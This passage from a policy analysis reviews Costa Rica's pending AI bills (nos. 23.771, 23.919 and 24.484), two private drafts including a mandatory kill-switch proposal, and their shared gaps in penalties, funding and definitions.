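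The institute took ten months to reply. Its lawyers advised opposing the bill because MICITT, as governing body, might interfere in university training and research, which the constitution protects. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025), issued by its council on 13 August, observed that the lawyers had concluded there was a definite problem but had described only a potential one, which would depend on how the government applied the law. The council found no direct effect on the institute's autonomy and asked for a clause barring any reading of MICITT's powers that would subordinate the universities. The council had the better argument, since the lawyers themselves had reasoned that MICITT "could" interfere. The University of Costa Rica's lawyers had also found no breach of autonomy in the April text.

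### Where the bill stands

The last detailed account of the bill's status also comes from the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica. In a July 2025 opinion that the council quoted in August, the institute's lawyers reported that the bill had been on the plenary's agenda since 23 October 2024 and that the Technical Services report was still missing.

Evidence from 2026 is thinner. A copy of the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's official 2023 text appeared online that February, but it has the old wording and does not show that the bill had advanced. The OECD's entry, *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica*, still listed it as a bill when an analyst updated the page on 17 May 2026, but the entry's description of the text was outdated, so the update is weak evidence that anyone had checked the bill's file. In September 2026 a trade chamber was promoting its own framework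 law to set clear rules for AI, according to *Cámara tecnológica propone ley para regular IA y criptoactivos en Costa Rica* (Murillo, 2026). This is consistent with the country still having no general AI law, but it does not show what happened to this bill.

No published record shows that the plenary has voted on the bill, amended it, extended its deadline or shelved it. The bill's last confirmed status, as of mid-2025, was pending in the plenary.

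A new Assembly took office in May 2026. Costa Rican deputies cannot serve consecutive terms, so none of the five sponsors or seven signatories is there to push the bill. A change of deputies does not end a bill. *Reforma constitucional para el establecimiento de causales de inelegibilidad* (Brown Young and Campos Cruz, 2025), a committee report on an unrelated proposal, lists a four-year deadline of 17 October 2026, after the changeover, for a bill filed on 17 October 2022. By the same count, file no. 23.771 expires on 30 May 2027 unless the deputies extend it.

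## Later proposals to regulate AI in Costa Rica

While file no. 23.771 was pending in the Assembly, deputies filed two other general AI bills. No. 23.919, from September 2023, mainly promotes AI, while no. 24.484, from August 2024, would require a ministry's permission before high-risk systems are used. Both now have substitute texts, and no published record shows that the plenary has passed either. Two private groups published drafts in 2026. These are not bills, because under article 123 of the constitution only deputies, the executive, or 5% of registered voters by petition can introduce one.

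### Promotion through a commission

Óscar Izquierdo Sandí, a deputy of the National Liberation Party, sponsored bill no. 23.919. The OECD's *Law for the Responsible Promotion of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica* (2026) dates the bill to October 2023, but the Forum on Information and Democracy and the law firm Morrison Foerster give 6 September. The earlier date is probably right, since the Forum links to a copy filed under September.

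The substitute text that the Assembly sent out in March 2025 has 48 articles, most of which are reproduced in Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.919* (2025). The text declares AI to be in the public interest, offers farmers incentives and cheaper credit for adopting it, and puts MICITT in charge of policy. An interinstitutional commission, CIDIA, would handle nearly everything else. The science minister or a delegate would chair it, and the other members would be a scientist and representatives of four other ministries, the public universities, the data protection agency and Camtic, the technology industry's chamber.

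CIDIA would have 29 powers, including writing a code of ethics, running the National AI Strategy, suspending systems whose harm cannot be mitigated and approving a "high-risk certificate". A committee of academics, officials and business representatives would first give an ethical and technical opinion, so Camtic would help to certify and suspend its own members' products.

This proposal specifies the size of its fines, unlike the ChatGPT draft. The fine would be five to twenty base salaries for working without the certificate, and five to ten for using AI to spread disinformation or deceive people with fake video, images or voices. The base salary is a reference amount for calculating penalties. At its 2025 level of 462,200 colones, the largest fine would be about US$18,000. Developers and users would also be liable for damage even without proof of fault.

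The fine for lacking a certificate is badly drafted. Article 47 penalizes anyone who develops or uses AI without a certificate, but article 8 mentions the certificate only for projects declared to be in the public interest. Read literally, the two articles could fine a bank with a private scoring model for lacking a certificate that is not available to it under article 8. Engineers at the University of Costa Rica asked the Assembly to limit the fine to declared projects.

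This bill, which nobody has attributed to a chatbot, also contains cosmetic errors. Someone apparently replaced "commission" with "CIDIA" throughout, so the Assembly's committee on public spending appears as the "CIDIA Permanente Especial". Article 46 still contains a note to complete a citation.

The universities worried mainly about research, because Article 23 would require academics working on AI to send CIDIA periodic reports so it could check that they were respecting fundamental rights. In May 2025, the council of the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica accepted that the bill did not directly breach the institute's autonomy, but it wanted explicit safeguards for research and teaching, and wanted universities to have only an advisory role on the new bodies.

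The Universidad de Costa Rica went further in February 2026 and recommended against approval until the Assembly had considered its comments, most of which it had already made about the original bill in April 2024. It called the text declarative rather than operative and found every administrative penalty deficient. It also warned that certification could price small companies out, although some of its own suggestions, such as compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, would add to those costs. More usefully, the university's legal office said the Assembly should combine its AI bills or risk passing inconsistent rules.

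The status of bill no. 23.919 is uncertain. By one account, it received a majority report on 6 March 2025 and was placed on the plenary's agenda, but the university recorded in February 2026 that the human rights committee was still studying it. Requests for comments dated 10 and 11 March 2025 are consistent with both accounts, because the committee handling no. 23.771 also consulted universities after voting. Under the four-year limit, no. 23.919 will expire on 6 September 2027 unless deputies extend the deadline.

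### Permission before use

The stated aim of bill no. 24.484 was to set procedures for public bodies that adopt AI, but its articles also covered private companies. As filed on 6 August 2024, it would have required disclosure of AI in consumer products and state authorisation for certain uses of AI, and it would have applied in some circumstances to people outside the country.

According to the Forum on Information and Democracy's summary, the bill also barred the use of AI to draft court judgments, executive decrees and legislative bills. This prohibition would have applied to the sponsors of no. 23.771, who used ChatGPT to draft it.

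Technical Services reviewed this bill, though it is not known to have reported on no. 23.771. Its report of 26 September, *Informe jurídico AL-DEST-IJU-306-2024* (Sancho Rivera, 2024), found that the rules for foreigners abroad could pass as written but would have an effect "little short of nil", because Costa Rica cannot enforce its law in another state's territory. The prohibitions carried no penalties, and no one was assigned to enforce them. The funding article listed budget transfers and donations but did not estimate what the work would cost.

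The report found a more practical problem in the ban on biometric identification, which allowed an exception only for serious crimes and with a court order. Taken to the extreme, the ban would have outlawed unlocking a phone with a fingerprint, even with the owner's consent. Sancho Rivera thought such an absolute ban might be unconstitutional. The bill also gave responsibility to a single MICITT "Directorate of Research, Development and Innovation", but the ministry had two directorates for those subjects.

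He concluded that, apart from the biometric ban, the bill was "soft law", a set of principles with little practical effect. He added that this was why it raised so few legal problems.

The science committee replaced the whole text on 23 October 2025. The new version, published by the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, has 16 articles and addresses several of these criticisms. It makes MICITT itself the regulator, requires officials to interpret the law's reach abroad narrowly, and drops the biometric ban. It defines a high-risk system as one that could harm fundamental rights, health or safety, or decisively affect access to things such as jobs, education and essential services. MICITT would have to evaluate and authorise these systems before use. Less risky systems would only have to meet transparency rules and follow good practice.

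Fines would range from one to fifteen base salaries in three bands, up to about US$14,000. That is a small sum for a large bank, but MICITT could also temporarily suspend a system or order an independent audit. The rejected loan applicant would be better protected under this proposal than under the 2024 text of no. 23.771, because she would have explicit rights to an explanation, to challenge the decision and to redress. The bank might need permission before scoring her, depending on whether a loan counts as an essential service.

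The executive would have 18 months to write a regulation covering much of the rest, including the risk categories, the evaluation procedure and the documents companies must provide. The funding article is hardly an improvement on the original, which Sancho Rivera had called superfluous because ministries can already spend their budgets on their duties. The same objection applies to the new article, which only lets MICITT use an existing budget programme.

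The committee made its own citation error in Article 14, which calculates fines under Law 7333, the law governing the organisation of the courts. The base salary used to calculate the fines comes from Law 7337, which no. 23.919 cites correctly.

The rewrite also narrowed the prohibitions. It bans social scoring by the state, subliminal manipulation aimed at vulnerable groups, and court decisions made without effective human participation. Deputies could again use AI to draft bills.

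The most criticized change concerned copyright. The original text prohibited training AI on protected works without their authors' permission. Debrús Jiménez (2026) reported in *Derechos de autor frente a la IA en pañales* that the committee removed this and three related provisions, and attributed the removal to a request from MICITT. The substitute text replaces the ban with a principle that copyright should be balanced against public access to knowledge, education and research. It gives no reason for the removal, and no public explanation from the ministry is known.

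Debrús Jiménez called the ban the only protection for authors against AI that the Assembly had discussed. That is fair with respect to training, though another bill, no. 25.171, would generally require consent before anyone publishes AI imitations of a person's voice or image, according to Morrison Foerster. Dropping the ban does not make unlicensed training legal, but it leaves authors to challenge the practice under existing copyright law. The ban would have been hard to enforce because most of the models Costa Ricans use are trained abroad.

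OECD's *Law for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026) still listed bill no. 24.484 as proposed or under development on 17 May 2026. The bill's four-year period ends on 6 August 2028.

### Two drafts from outside the Assembly

Tania Aizenman, a technology entrepreneur with a background in bitcoin, submitted a draft on AI and robotics to the Assembly's citizen-proposals office in August 2026. She founded Alygn, an AI governance company registered in Texas, and leads it with Cynthia Córdoba, a former deputy. According to Murillo's *Ticas impulsan iniciativa para que IA esté al servicio de la humanidad* (2026), they chose Costa Rica for its reputation for democracy and peace.

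Unlike the deputies' bills, their draft treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Murillo (2026), in *Presentan proyecto de ley para gobernanza de IA y robótica*, reported that every AI system or robot operating in the country would need a kill switch that only people could activate and no system could disable. Each use would leave a permanent record and trigger a notice to the authorities. An inspector could test the kill switch on a robot or an autonomous agent, but requiring one for a spam filter is pointless. For a model running on servers abroad, the requirement faces the same limit that Technical Services found in no. 24.484.

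The draft would also create a "dignity" certificate. An international consortium of universities would check whether a system met eight minimum criteria, including treating people with dignity, keeping to its declared functions and allowing human review. Alygn separately promotes its own method for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, so deputies would want to know what the company stood to gain from the certificate, even though universities would run the test. A final part would make Costa Rica the seat of a voluntary mechanism through which Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies could coordinate to prevent disasters, though none is known to have agreed to take part.

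CBIAT, a chamber of blockchain and AI businesses, presented the second draft in September. The 808-article framework law on "digital sovereignty" covers AI, privacy, digital identity, smart contracts and crypto-assets. Stephanie Sánchez, the chamber's president, told Murillo that they did not want "a very complex instrument". The chamber plans to split the draft into eight bills, starting with a law of general guarantees, with the others to follow over three to six months. It says the text is open to revision and has invited deputies to take part.

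Splitting the text would make each bill easier to read, but it would add eight bills to the three on AI that the Assembly has not managed to finish. No deputy is known to have adopted either draft.

### The new government's position

President Laura Fernández took office in May 2026 and announced a package of bills after 100 days. La República's *Estos son los proyectos que anunció hoy Laura Fernández* (2026) listed seven bills, and La Nación's *Estos son los ocho nuevos proyectos de ley* listed eight. Both articles led with subjects other than AI, including government offices, the national training institute and the comptroller. No AI bill is known to have been filed since the new Assembly began work. Asamblea Legislativa's *Ley para la promoción de tecnologías digitales emergentes para el desarrollo* (2026), a bill to promote emerging technologies including AI, was already circulating in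 February.

MICITT has continued its policy work and agreed with the United Nations Development Programme on an assessment of AI in the country, which identified governance and narrowing digital divides as priorities (Murillo, 2026, *Evaluación de IA*). Camtic has asked for a modern legal framework and a stronger MICITT with its own budget for the job (Murillo, 2026, *Informáticos*). Camtic is an industry lobby, so its request for a better-funded regulator is some evidence that the funding problem is real.

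### The faults these texts share

The later bills share many of the ChatGPT draft's gaps in duties, penalties and funding.

| | 2023 text of no. 23.771 | No. 23.919, substitute text | No. 24.484, as filed | No. 24.484, substitute text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems under the strictest rules | "High risk", undefined | High risk, in terms the university found imprecise | Uses in listed "primary impact" areas | High risk, defined broadly; categories left to regulation |
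| Penalties | Fines and bans of unstated size | Fines of 5–20 base salaries | None | Fines of 1–15 base salaries; temporary bans |
| Funding | State funding, no amount | "Necessary resources" plus income from fines | Transfers and donations, no amount | MICITT's existing budget |

The ChatGPT draft is most fairly compared with bill no. 24.484 as filed, because no committee had revised either text. The later bill was no better on penalties or funding, and it put a nonexistent directorate in charge. These weaknesses therefore seem common to Costa Rican AI bills rather than introduced by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT draft's false constitutional references are a more serious fault than the one-digit error involving Law 7333.

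Daniel Rodríguez Maffioli, who runs the legal technology company Datalex Latam, offers an explanation for the shared faults. He argues in his slides, *Regulación de la IA*, that Latin American bills borrow heavily from the EU's AI Act and pay little attention to local needs and capacities. The European law depends on trained, funded regulators, which the region mostly lacks, and imposes compliance costs that small firms struggle to meet. He lists the three Costa Rican bills and gives examples of rules that may be impossible to follow, such as requiring transparency from systems that nobody can interpret or banning bias in training data.

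The Universidad de Costa Rica's reviewers made much the same point about no. 23.919. They wrote that practically every AI application has some bias, so the law should measure how much harm that bias does. The funding row of the table also supports Rodríguez Maffioli's critique, since none of these texts estimates the cost of supervision. His critique applies less to the ChatGPT draft, because the AI Act's influence is visible only in the committee's rewrite.

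His claim that no country in the region had a comprehensive AI law in force is out of date. *Regulacion IA* (2025), a regional survey, names Peru and El Salvador as the first two with AI laws in effect.

There is a reasonable case for passing broad principles anyway and filling in the detail later. A Costa Rican bill can take years to reach a vote, while the executive can amend a regulation without one. A list of risky systems written in 2023 would already need revising. Principles would give judges something to apply in the meantime. The 18 months in bill no. 24.484 would let MICITT consult before it imposed costs on anyone.

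The argument is weaker for fines. A company should be able to read in the law itself what it can be punished for, but bill no. 24.484 leaves much of that to a regulation with "non-exhaustive" examples. The bill also sets no consequence if the executive misses its deadline.

Rodríguez Maffioli wants a different kind of gradual regulation. He would update existing laws on data, consumers, crime and cybersecurity, give each sector's regulators more power, and test new rules in sandboxes before applying them generally. No. 23.919 does part of this by letting CIDIA set up test spaces and name sectoral regulators. His approach would probably work better for the loan applicant than a general AI law, because the financial regulator already supervises her bank and could require it to explain a refusal.

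It might not be any quicker, though. Costa Rica's data protection law dates from 2011, and a bill to replace it, filed in 2022, had still not passed as of February 2025, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy.
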